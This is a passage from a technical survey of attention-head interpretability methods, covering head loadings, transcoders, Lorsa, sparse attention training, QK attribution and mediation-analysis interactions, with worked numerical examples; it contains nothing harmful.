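and each term of the sum is the "head loading" of one head h. Its factors are:

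- a_f and a_g, the activations of the source and target features on this prompt;
- v_f and v_g, the directions of the two features in the residual stream;
- W_OV,h v_f, what head h would write for one unit of the source if it gave all its attention to position s, so that the product with v_g measures how far this output points along the target feature;
- A_h(t, s), the attention that head h at position t actually gives to position s.

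Suppose the activations are 2 and 3, so that their product is 6, and the layer has three heads:

| Head | v_gᵀ W_OV,h v_f | Attention weight | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.50 | 0.80 | +2.4 |
| D | −0.25 | 0.40 | −0.6 |
| E | 1.00 | 0.05 | +0.3 |

The attention part of the edge is 2.1. Head C contributes 114% of this, which is possible because head D's contribution is negative. Head E's OV matrix is the best suited to this edge, but the head barely attends to the source.

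The formula covers only what a head writes directly into the stream. In a model that runs attention before the MLP, some of the head's output also reaches the target through that layer's MLP, and the loading leaves this route out. The formula also doesn't explain why head C's attention weight was 0.8. To explain attention weights, Kamath and colleagues break down the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position.

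### Three places for the features

Kamath and colleagues considered three ways to build the checkpoints. They could replace the attention layers with multi-token transcoders, train SAEs on the output of each attention layer and add those features to a transcoder graph, or train SAEs on the residual stream.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe their experiments with the first two, though they ask readers to treat the results like early findings at a lab meeting. A multi-token transcoder first computes a feature's activation at every source position, as an SAE would. It then moves these activations with a mixture of the model's own attention patterns and writes the result at the destination. The output of feature f at position t is

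d_f · Σₛ [ Σₕ c_h A_h(t, s) ] · a_f(s)

where the weights c_h say how much the feature uses each head. Jermyn and colleagues call these weights the feature's head loading vector. Despite the name, they differ from the head loadings of an edge: training fixes the weights once for each feature, whereas the loadings of an edge depend on the prompt.

Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising inputs, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Other features performed induction and relied mainly on known induction heads. When the researchers limited each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and more of its features connected tokens that seemed unrelated. They take this as moderate evidence for attention superposition,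 in which the model spreads one behaviour over several heads and each head takes part in several behaviours. If they are right, a list of the top heads for an edge may not correspond to any one mechanism.

SAEs on attention outputs are easier to train because they need only one token position at a time. Added to a transcoder graph, they show at which layer and position attention acted. But SAE features have no fixed relation to heads and show only where information arrived, so Jermyn and colleagues generally preferred multi-token transcoders. Adding the SAE features also made the graphs less readable than they had expected. The new features often resembled those already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

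In both designs, small errors in each layer's replacement build up in the residual stream from layer to layer. Kamath and colleagues found that error nodes then dominated the attributions. They chose an SAE on the residual stream because it describes the whole stream again at every layer, so it does not carry over errors from earlier reconstructions.

| | Multi-token transcoders | SAEs on attention outputs | SAEs on the residual stream |
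|---|---|---|---|
| What the features describe | movement between positions | what attention delivers | everything in the stream |
| Share of each head | fixed for each feature | varies with the prompt | varies with the prompt |
| Errors | accumulate over layers | accumulate over layers | do not accumulate |
| Effects through MLPs | linear if transcoders replace the MLPs | linear if transcoders replace the MLPs | not linear |

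The last row shows the drawback of using residual-stream features. In a transcoder graph, transcoders replace the MLPs, so each remaining threshold belongs to a feature that the reader can inspect. Between two residual-stream features, the signal still passes through the original MLP, and its effect has to be calculated from a gradient. Suppose an MLP neuron outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the source feature contributes 3 to the input and everything else contributes −2, the output is 1. The gradient method attributes 3 to the source, but removing the source would lower the output by only 1. On another prompt, where the rest contributes −4, the neuron is off and the same source gets an attribution of 0. Kamath and colleagues accept the risk that such attributions are hard to interpret or apply only to the prompt being studied. The head loadings don't have this problem,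 because attention with frozen patterns is linear.

There may be a second drawback. Jermyn and colleagues also trained SAE features without regard to attention, then moved each through a single head. These features were much harder to interpret than those of a multi-token transcoder with the same one-head limit, which had learned jointly what to move and how to move it. The experiment doesn't show whether SAE features would be as hard to interpret with all heads available, as they are in Kamath and colleagues' graphs.

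The third design also works outside language. Kim, Kim and colleagues used about 6,600 SAE features of the residual stream across all layers to build circuits for vision transformers, which process images. They report that the circuits are faithful and much simpler than the original computation.

### Sparse replacements for attention layers

Multi-token transcoders reuse the model's attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns arise. In an earlier, more ambitious attempt, Jermyn and colleagues trained an attention layer with many more, simpler heads to imitate the original layer. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the results were messy and the training problems were hard to solve.

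He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got a similar design to work. Their low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, has thousands of heads per layer, and each of them reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction. A head's activation at position t is a single number,

z(t) = Σₛ A(t, s) · w_vᵀ x(s)

and only the K heads with the largest activations write anything at that position. In Pythia-160M, each Lorsa layer has about 6,000 heads in place of 12, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, it has about 32,000 in place of 32, with 128 active. The replacement has eight times as many parameters as the original layer. Queries and keys can't shrink to one dimension in the same way, because the imitation gets much worse. They keep their original size, and groups of heads share them to save parameters.

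Since z(t) is a sum over positions, we can read each earlier token's contribution directly from its term. He and colleagues give the example of "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, where three Lorsa heads carry each number to the last position. For the first number, one head responds to values from 27 to 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

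Their results also support attention superposition. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to several of the model's own heads. One performs induction only for the word "you", a function that two heads in layer 5 of Pythia-160M share almost equally. When He and colleagues used automated ratings to compare Lorsa heads with SAE features, Lorsa scored higher in six comparisons and lower in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference.

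*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced public tools for graphs based on models that replace both parts of each layer. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University that includes some of Lorsa's developers, built these "complete replacement models" by combining transcoders with Lorsa. The first supported model is Qwen3-1.7B. According to the release page, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, each Lorsa node comes with the query and key features that contributed most to its attention.

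These graphs represent attention as nodes instead of as part of an edge. If Lorsa replaces every attention layer, a signal from position 3 can reach position 7 only through a Lorsa node, so the graph shows each crossing separately. However, every attention layer now has an error term, as does every MLP, and Kamath and colleagues turned to the residual stream because of accumulated error. The announcement gives no figures for the size of the errors.

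Lorsa also learns its own queries and keys, and He and colleagues found that these are not just copies of the model's. Lorsa could therefore produce the right output by attending to the wrong positions. A post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes this as a general risk of imitating a computation. The imitation can be accurate and easy to interpret but work differently from the model, and then fail on unfamiliar inputs. Replacing one step at a time limits how far the imitation can diverge from the model. Multi-token transcoders avoid this risk for attention patterns because they use the model's own.

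### Training a model to use fewer attention links

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) change the model instead of the method of analysis. They add a gate to every pair of positions in every head, and the query and key determine how likely the gate is to be open. A closed gate sets the attention weight to zero without scaling up the others, so a head writes nothing if all its gates are closed. Further training minimizes the expected number of open gates while holding the model's loss (average next-token prediction error) near a chosen target.

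| | GPT-2 small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Pairs of positions still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Training time on one H100 GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. A loss increase of 0.02 means that the probability of the correct next token falls by about 2% on average, and 0.04 means about 4%. OLMo-7B also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B retrieved hidden facts about as accurately as the dense version, scoring 0.919 against 0.918 on one task and 0.922 against 0.925 on another.

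To see how attention carries each edge, Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the dense and sparse versions of GPT-2. They then computed, for each head,

score(h) = edge − edge with head h blocked

where both edges come from the same frozen, linear model. This needs no checkpoints, because it measures everything that passes through a head without listing the paths. But a chain of two heads counts towards the score of both. In the earlier example with an edge of 4, head A scores 2 × (1.5 + 1.0) = 5 and head B scores 2 × (−0.5 + 1.0) = 1, which add up to 6. The scores are therefore better for ranking heads than for dividing an edge among them. The same formula works for a single pair of positions within a head.

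Across ten graphs, reaching 90% of an edge's total attribution took 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the dense one. Analysing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours, because closed pairs have a score of exactly zero.

A large reduction in pairs is unsurprising, since the training penalized open pairs directly. It is also much smaller than the roughly 450-fold reduction in pairs available to the model, so dense GPT-2 must already have concentrated most of each edge on a small fraction of its pairs. The result for heads is more informative, because the training objective had no term for the number of heads.

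For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues examined the edges from features for "large" to the logit of "small". Five heads carried 80% of the attribution in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the dense model. The five heads are all in late layers and move information directly from the position of "large" to the last position, so they work in parallel rather than in a chain. They also ranked heads by activation patching on a task of copying a sequence of letters. Nine heads accounted for 90% of the sparse model's preference for the right answer, while in the dense model it took 61.

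These small circuits come from a sparse model whose attention is organized differently from the original's. On the Mary-and-John and later-year tasks, the dense and sparse versions of GPT-2 shared only 40% to 50% of their most important heads. For individual pairs of positions within a head, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. From layer 5 onward, the sparse model also stopped attending to the first token, while the dense model continued to, presumably because it has no gates to close. Draye and colleagues regard such differences as an intended result of the training, but because of them, an edge traced in the sparse model may have taken a different route in the original. It is also unknown whether attribution graphs simplify as much in larger models, because training cross-layer transcoders on OLMo-7B required too much compute.

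## Explaining why a head attends where it does

Head loadings show which heads carried an edge between two features, but not why those heads attended to the source's position. Kamath and colleagues use QK attribution to explain this. It splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position.

The score before the softmax, x(t)ᵀ W_QK x(s) / √d, is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either residual stream if the other stays fixed. An SAE writes each stream as a sum of active features, a constant and an error:

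x(t) = Σᵢ fᵢ(t) vᵢ + b + ε(t)

Substituting this for both streams and multiplying out gives

score(t, s) = (1/√d) · [ Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(t) fⱼ(s) · vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ + terms containing b or ε ]

Each term of the double sum gives the contribution of one pair of features. The factor vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ depends only on the weights of the head and the SAE, and it is multiplied by the two features' activations on the prompt. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs and 404 terms that involve the constant or the error. All these terms add up exactly to the score, and the researcher sorts them by size and reads the largest. If the model normalizes the stream before computing queries and keys, the feature directions have to go through a linear version of that step first.

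As an invented example, take the earlier Aunt Sally prompt with the name changed to "Mary Sue", so that it ends "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary". A head at the last "Mary" attends to "Sue". Suppose the query has two active features, with activations of 2 and 1, and the key also has two, with activations of 3 and 2. If the weight factors, including the division by √d, are 0.5, 0.05, −0.1 and 0.8, the contributions are:

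| Query feature | Key: "token after 'Mary'" (3) | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

The four pairs add up to 4.5. If the terms with the constant and the error add another 0.5, the score is 5.0. Removing "name of an aunt or uncle" from the key deletes the right-hand column and lowers the score by 1.8.

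Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with two strong pairs and weak cross terms. The head therefore tests for two separate matches. If it tested for a single mixture of both properties, the table would have rank 1, and the products of its two diagonals would be equal. Here they are 4.8 and −0.06. The real table was more complicated. For example, the constant on the query side interacted with features for names in general on the key side, which makes these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

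### The two hops behind "Sally"

In the original Aunt Sally prompt, the earlier hop takes information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". Most edges between these tokens connect an "Aunt" feature to a feature for "last token was Aunt", and the same few heads carry nearly all the strong edges. These heads' attention scores come mainly from "first name" features in the query at "Sally" and "title preceding name" features in the key at "Aunt". The key features also respond to words such as "Mr."

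These heads serve the same role as the previous-token head in the standard account of induction, but their feature pairs do not encode distance, so they would match any first name with any title in the text. Kamath and colleagues expect position to matter when several titled names are present, but do not establish whether it does.

The later hop moves "Sally" to the end of the prompt, where it activates "say Sally" features and raises the name's logit. The attention scores for this hop combine a preference for names in general with a preference for names of aunts and uncles.

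To test this account, Kamath and colleagues picked the heads with the highest loadings between the two tokens, roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" up or down, but only where these heads compute their attention scores. They left the values unchanged, so a head that still attended to "Sally" could still copy the name. Removing the features stopped the repetition completely, and the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

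The experiment is good evidence that the features act through routing, but weaker evidence about any particular head, because so many heads had to change at once. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads start attending to it instead. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

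### Checking the colour of a banana

Haiku answers "Yes" to the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first computes a banana's colour and then compares it with the stated one.

They traced the answers backwards. "Yes" depended on a "correct answer" feature, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" depended on a feature for false statements about equalities, which received input from a feature for discordant statements. Both paths led back to the "banana" token, where the features were mostly generic ones for nouns, along with some for bananas. The differences between the two prompts did not explain why one set of features would indicate a plausible property and the other a discordant statement.

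The difference was in the heads that carried the edges. One set, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, carried the edge in the yellow prompt, and another set, the discordance heads, carried it in the red prompt. QK attribution showed why. The query is at the colour word and the key is at "banana", and the pairs contribute to the scores with these signs:

| Query and key | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
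|---|---|---|
| "yellow" and "banana" | positive | negative |
| "red" and "banana" | negative | positive |

A colour that fits the noun makes the concordance heads attend to "banana", and their OV matrices convert the information at that token into the "plausible properties" feature. A colour that doesn't fit makes the discordance heads attend there, and their OV matrices produce the "discordant statements" feature. The comparison thus takes place in the attention scores. A graph with frozen attention patterns has an edge from "banana" in both prompts but can't show why those heads attended to it.

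In the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues then strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the query input to both sets of heads. The concordance heads attended less from the colour word to "banana", and the discordance heads attended more. Even moderate steering changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind also changed the answer, and scaling several heads strengthened the effect.

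The concordance heads had to be steered more strongly to turn "No" into "Yes" than the discordance heads did to turn "Yes" into "No". As a possible explanation, Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so that "Yes" requires a match on every aspect, while one clear mismatch is enough for "No".

The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The query at "23" has features for numbers separated by 5, which interact with the "5" or "6" in the key. The eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. This supports the account without relying on an SAE, since positive eigenvalues roughly mean that a head gives high scores to keys that resemble the query. It is unknown how many kinds of property the heads can check.

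### Opposites and multiple choice

For the French prompt "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("the opposite of 'small' is"), a limited set of heads turns "small" features into "large" features. Suppressing "opposite" features in these heads' queries made the model predict "petit" or a synonym instead of "grand". Suppressing "adjective" features in their keys had a similar but smaller effect.

When Haiku is asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, the heads that select the answer respond to "correct answer" features in the keys. The constant in the query contributes to this preference on every prompt, and the preference becomes stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested the mechanism by moving "correct answer" features from one option to another. They couldn't find out how those features arise, and so how the model identifies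 the correct option, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that a "correct answer" feature can't be the only mechanism. A decoder computes its activations at option (A) before it processes the other options, so if the question asks which of the listed numbers is largest, it can't mark (A) as correct at that point. The post also reports, based on the direct effects of heads on the output, that models seem to use a similar mechanism for questions where such a feature could work and questions where it couldn't.

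*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the same head in Haiku has a broader role. When the researchers examined it across ordinary text, none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. In sentiment classification and dialogue, too, the head seems to attend to whatever the model has marked as relevant and then copies content from that position. The "correct answer" feature is nearly orthogonal to the other features that mark relevant content in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. The researchers' best guess is that the head has a single general function, though they checked only a handful of examples.

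Attributions for individual prompts can also suggest a rule that is too general. Another Haiku head links the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Its attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the last three digits, which suggests that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

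### From scores to attention weights

QK attribution explains a score, but the head's output depends on the attention weights, which the softmax computes from the scores of all positions. In the numerical example, "Sue" had a score of 5.0. If the only other position the head can attend to has a score of 4.0, "Sue" gets 73% of the attention. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key for "Sue" lowers its score to 3.2 and its weight to 31%. But if the other position has the same feature and removing it there also lowers that score by 1.8, the weight on "Sue" stays at 73%.

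Some large terms have no effect on the attention weights. A query feature paired with the constant b in the key adds the same amount to every position's score, apart from differences in normalization, and the softmax cancels this shared amount. A list of terms sorted by size can therefore begin with one that doesn't explain where the head attended.

A head may also attend to one position because something suppresses its attention to the others. The relevant negative terms are then in the attributions for those other positions. Kamath and colleagues computed these attributions too, but had to search through them by hand to find the important ones.

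One Haiku head in Luger and colleagues' study depends heavily on such suppression. They wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to a country when one of them is in another country. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The reason lies in the head's weights:

| Average cosine similarity | Country and its own cities | Country and foreign cities |
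|---|---|---|
| Head's queries and keys | −0.47 | +0.01 |
| Residual stream | +0.17 | not given |

The head reverses the sign of the natural similarity between a country and its cities, so it attends to the foreign city largely because the others get low scores.

In ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The largest term in the attribution paired an "Ivory Coast" feature in the query with a "Zambian" feature in the key. An earlier head had written the Zambian feature to "a" after attending from there to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. The lower value for Zambia fits a rule that a country suppresses attention to its own features, but 0.27 is far below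 0.87, so the rule doesn't fully explain the attention from "Ivory". Luger and colleagues regard the rule as part of what the head does with places.

Suppression may be common in smaller models too. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) tries to describe the output features of GPT-2 small's heads with simple rules, in which one feature in the current token and one in an earlier token produce a response. It finds distractors, features whose presence inhibits the expected response, as early as the first layer. Over a third of these rules had at least one distractor. The pipeline extracts rules automatically, so a similar one might replace some of the manual search.

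With rotary position embeddings, the contribution of a feature pair also depends on the distance between the tokens. If the pair's query and key vectors are both (1, 0), their dot product is 1 at distance zero, but 0.5 at a distance that rotates one by 60 degrees relative to the other. The expansion still works, but it needs different weight factors for each distance, and the feature labels alone don't show the effect of position.

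### Decompositions without a learned dictionary

An SAE adds error terms to the expansion, and its features may not match the directions that a head responds to. The head's own weights provide another way to split the score. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple parts:

W_QK = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each part has a query direction uₖ, a key direction vₖ and a strength σₖ, which is called a singular value. Leaving out the division by √d, the score becomes

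score(t, s) = Σₖ ( x(t)·uₖ ) σₖ ( vₖ·x(s) )

For a head in GPT-2 small, this sum is exact and has at most 64 terms. But the directions have no labels, and they must be orthogonal to one another even though a model's features need not be, so it's not obvious that the directions should correspond to features.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) examined this in a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions. They trained a head to attend when one chosen feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the head's top pair of singular vectors pointed along those two features. They also proved that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions. With features as unevenly spread as GPT-2's, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75. In a larger toy model, where the head had to recognize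 20 pairs of features, all the pairs aligned with singular vectors, because training also made the relevant features nearly orthogonal.

The features of a real model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. If singular vectors match features, and only a few features cause a head to attend to a position, then a few terms of the sum should account for that attention. They measured each position's score relative to the average score of the other positions, which cancels any term that is the same at every position. For the heads in Pythia-160M's Mary-and-John circuit, one to four terms were typically enough to account for the full relative score, and fewer were needed as training progressed.

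The terms with the largest contributions often had some of the smallest singular values, so the result doesn't come from a few dominant directions in the matrix. When Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few terms. Their count may still make the heads look simpler than they are, because it stops once the largest terms add up to the total, and the remaining terms can be sizeable if they cancel one another.

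*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition to trace circuits, with a method called ACC++. The method starts from one head attending to one token. It splits the residual stream at the query into the outputs of all earlier components, and projects each output onto each singular direction. Each pair of component and direction is a candidate signal. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has 118 earlier components and 64 directions, which gives about 7,500 candidates. ACC++ treats the key side the same way.

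The method ranks the candidate signals by integrated gradients on the attention weight, then removes them one by one, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold. Each removed signal becomes an edge, and the method repeats the process for every attention head that sent one. Because it uses the attention weight rather than the score, it accounts for competition between positions. It also builds the effects of biases and rotary embeddings into the token vectors, so each head needs only one W_QK.

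All of this needs only one forward pass of the model, with no counterfactual prompt. In mediation terms, each removal measures a direct effect on the attention weight, since nothing between the component and the head recomputes. On the Mary-and-John task, the circuits were much smaller than those of ACC, an earlier version that approximated the softmax with a linear function:

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B |
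|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes, ACC | 205 | 123 | 688 |
| Nodes, ACC++ | 85 | 76 | 87 |
| Edges, ACC | 639 | 354 | 7,086 |
| Edges, ACC++ | 154 | 147 | 215 |
| Interpretable signals, ACC++ | 63% | 50% | 31% |

Franco and colleagues labeled the signals by having a language model describe the texts that activated each one most. A signal counted as interpretable if a language model judge matched the description to those texts significantly more often than to random ones. This is a fairly weak test, and more than two-thirds of the signals in Gemma, the largest of the three models, still failed it.

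The circuits show that one head can do the same job in response to different signals. In GPT-2 small, they fall into two clusters, depending on whether the answer is the first or second name, and name mover 9.9 appears in both. When the answer is the second name, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and the name mover attends to "Kelly". When the answer is the first name, the signals represent more general cues about parallel or repeated structure.

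Head 8.6 is one of the S-inhibition heads, which Wang and colleagues had already found to act through the name movers' queries. ACC++ adds a description of what the head sends, "second item in a pair", which fits their finding that position matters more than the name. In Pythia-160M, by contrast, the circuits cluster by the wording of the sentence. The method has no fixed rule for choosing the threshold. It also doesn't trace signals back through MLPs, so if an MLP wrote the signal, the circuit doesn't show which earlier components caused it to.

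*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) uses a contrastive covariance method to find small subspaces in which particular properties of the query and key match, and reports that some of these subspaces are interpretable in large language models.

### Which features take part in attention

The weight factors in QK attribution can also help without a prompt. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compute them for every pair of SAE features in a layer and every head in the next layer. They then treat each feature in turn as the query, with all the features as keys, and apply the softmax. A feature counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten strongest keys receive over 95% of this simulated attention. It counts as a key hub if its ten strongest queries give it, on average, more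 than 25% of their attention.

These are predictions from weights alone, so Liu and Deng tested them by removing features on real prompts. They compared each specialist or hub with another feature in neither group that was active at the same position and had a direction vector of similar length:

| | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Median effect on attention, relative to the control | 43 to 2,161 times | 9 to 37 times |
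| Share of pairs where its effect was larger | 93% to 100% | 88% to 98% |

The ranges cover 35 sets of up to 100 pairs. The ratios are so large partly because controls with little role in attention can have effects close to zero. The shares are clearer evidence that the weights predict which features influence attention.

In Gemma-2, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, matching the model's alternation between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the whole text. Liu and Deng found no such pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, which does not alternate its attention this way. In most layers of Gemma-2, features that promote a coherent group of output words were less involved in attention than other features. A researcher who keeps only the features with clear verbal labels may therefore discard some that control where heads attend.

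The simulated softmax includes pairs of features that may never occur in the same text, and it ignores how strongly each feature is active. It also covers only the next layer's heads, so a feature that doesn't affect those heads could still influence attention in later layers. Liu and Deng's figures are more useful for choosing which features to examine than for explaining attention on a given prompt, which still requires the activations at each position.

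## When direct and mediated effects do not add up

When Kamath and colleagues stopped some heads from attending to "Sally", later heads seemed to take over. A head's importance can depend on what the rest of the model is doing, and the mediated interaction (INT) measures that dependence. With the counterfactual prompt as the baseline, INT is the total indirect effect (TIE), measured by noising, minus the pure indirect effect (PIE), measured by denoising.

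### Interaction as curvature

The residual stream just after a head is the sum of the head's output and everything that bypasses the head. Between the counterfactual and the clean prompt, the head's output changes by δ_M and the bypass by δ_B. Let z′ be the stream in the counterfactual run, and let Ψ be the function that turns the stream into the final metric. The four runs of the mediation analysis then evaluate Ψ at the corners of a parallelogram, and

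INT = [ Ψ(z′ + δ_M + δ_B) − Ψ(z′ + δ_B) ] − [ Ψ(z′ + δ_M) − Ψ(z′) ]

The first bracket is the TIE and the second is the PIE. For a smooth Ψ, Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the fundamental theorem of calculus twice, once along each change, and get

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) averaged over the parallelogram. In other words, the interaction is the head's change times the bypass's change times the average curvature of everything downstream. Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 0, the head adds 2 and the bypass adds 3:

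| Metric | Head only | Bypass only | Both | PIE | TIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 4 | 9 | 25 | 4 | 16 | +12 |
| 5z | 10 | 15 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10z − z² | 16 | 21 | 25 | 16 | 4 | −12 |

The total effect is 25 in every row. If the metric rises faster and faster, the head seems more important when the researcher removes it than when they insert it. The reverse is true if the metric levels off.

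The interaction is zero whenever the effects of the two changes add. This includes the cases where either change is zero or where Ψ is affine (linear plus a constant) between the four runs. None of these conditions requires Ψ to be smooth.

Similar prompts keep both changes small. Halving both cuts the interaction to about a quarter, but the PIE and the direct effect only to about half. This is why Vig and colleagues, whose prompts differed in one pronoun, found almost no interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also gradually moved the patched output of single heads in GPT-2 small from its clean to its counterfactual value. For the six heads they plot, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula predicts when only one of the two changes grows and the curvature stays similar.

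Toy models can hide the problem for a different reason. Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights, so researchers use the compiled models to test whether a method finds a known circuit. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A patched component and the path that bypasses it therefore rarely feed into the same operation. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and input. A method that works on such models may still fail on a trained one.

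### Two rankings of the same heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of each model by PIE and by TIE, using exact patching. The correlation between the rankings was high only when the two prompts were close:

| Task and model | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | one word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | names swapped | 0.919 |
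| Gender bias, GPT-2 small | not broken down | 0.603 |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | different starting year | 0.513 |
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| Mary and John, GPT-2 medium | three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Later year, GPT-2 XL | different starting year | 0.10 |

A rank correlation over all heads gives the order of unimportant heads as much weight as the order of important ones, so low values may overstate the disagreement that matters. But the Mary-and-John circuit shows that the important heads move too. These are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs with unrelated names, in units of the logit difference:

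| Head | Role | PIE | INT | TIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | duplicate token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | previous token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |
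| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 can raise the preference for "Mary" by 2.6 on its own, but removing it from the clean run lowers that preference by only 0.3. Head 9.6 has the second-largest PIE of all 144 heads, yet removing it makes the model slightly better at the task.

The published circuit has 26 heads, and neither ranking recovers all of them in its top 26. The top 26 by PIE include only one of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, 5.5. The top 26 by TIE include all nine, but the four backup heads that most resemble name movers drop from ranks 4–12 by PIE to ranks 15–128 by TIE.

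The PIE also varies a lot across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation is larger than its mean.

### Chains across positions

The heads with a PIE near zero are the early steps of the circuit. They record that "John" has occurred before, and later heads use this to steer the name movers towards "Mary". The counterfactual prompt contains neither name. Inserting an induction head's clean output into the run on that prompt may change where the name movers attend, but there is no "Mary" for them to copy.

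In a simplified example, a name mover head gives the answer's position an attention weight of 0.75 in the clean run, and the content there favours "Mary" by 4. In the counterfactual run, these values are 0.25 and 0.

| | Counterfactual content (0) | Clean content (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual weight (0.25) | 0 | 1 |
| Clean weight (0.75) | 0 | 3 |

Restoring the weight alone doesn't change the output, so the routing has a pure indirect effect (PIE) of 0. Removing the weight from the clean run lowers the output from 3 to 1, so the routing has a total indirect effect (TIE) of 2. Any earlier head that acts only through this weight also has a PIE of 0.

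Suppose instead that a chain of heads only moves content. One head copies a signal from position 3 to position 5, a second copies it from 5 to 7, and both attend to the same positions on either prompt. The second head's output is then linear in what the first one wrote. Inserting the first head's clean output at position 5 delivers the whole signal to position 7, so the first head's PIE and TIE are equal when measured there. Later MLPs and normalization can still create an interaction in the logits.

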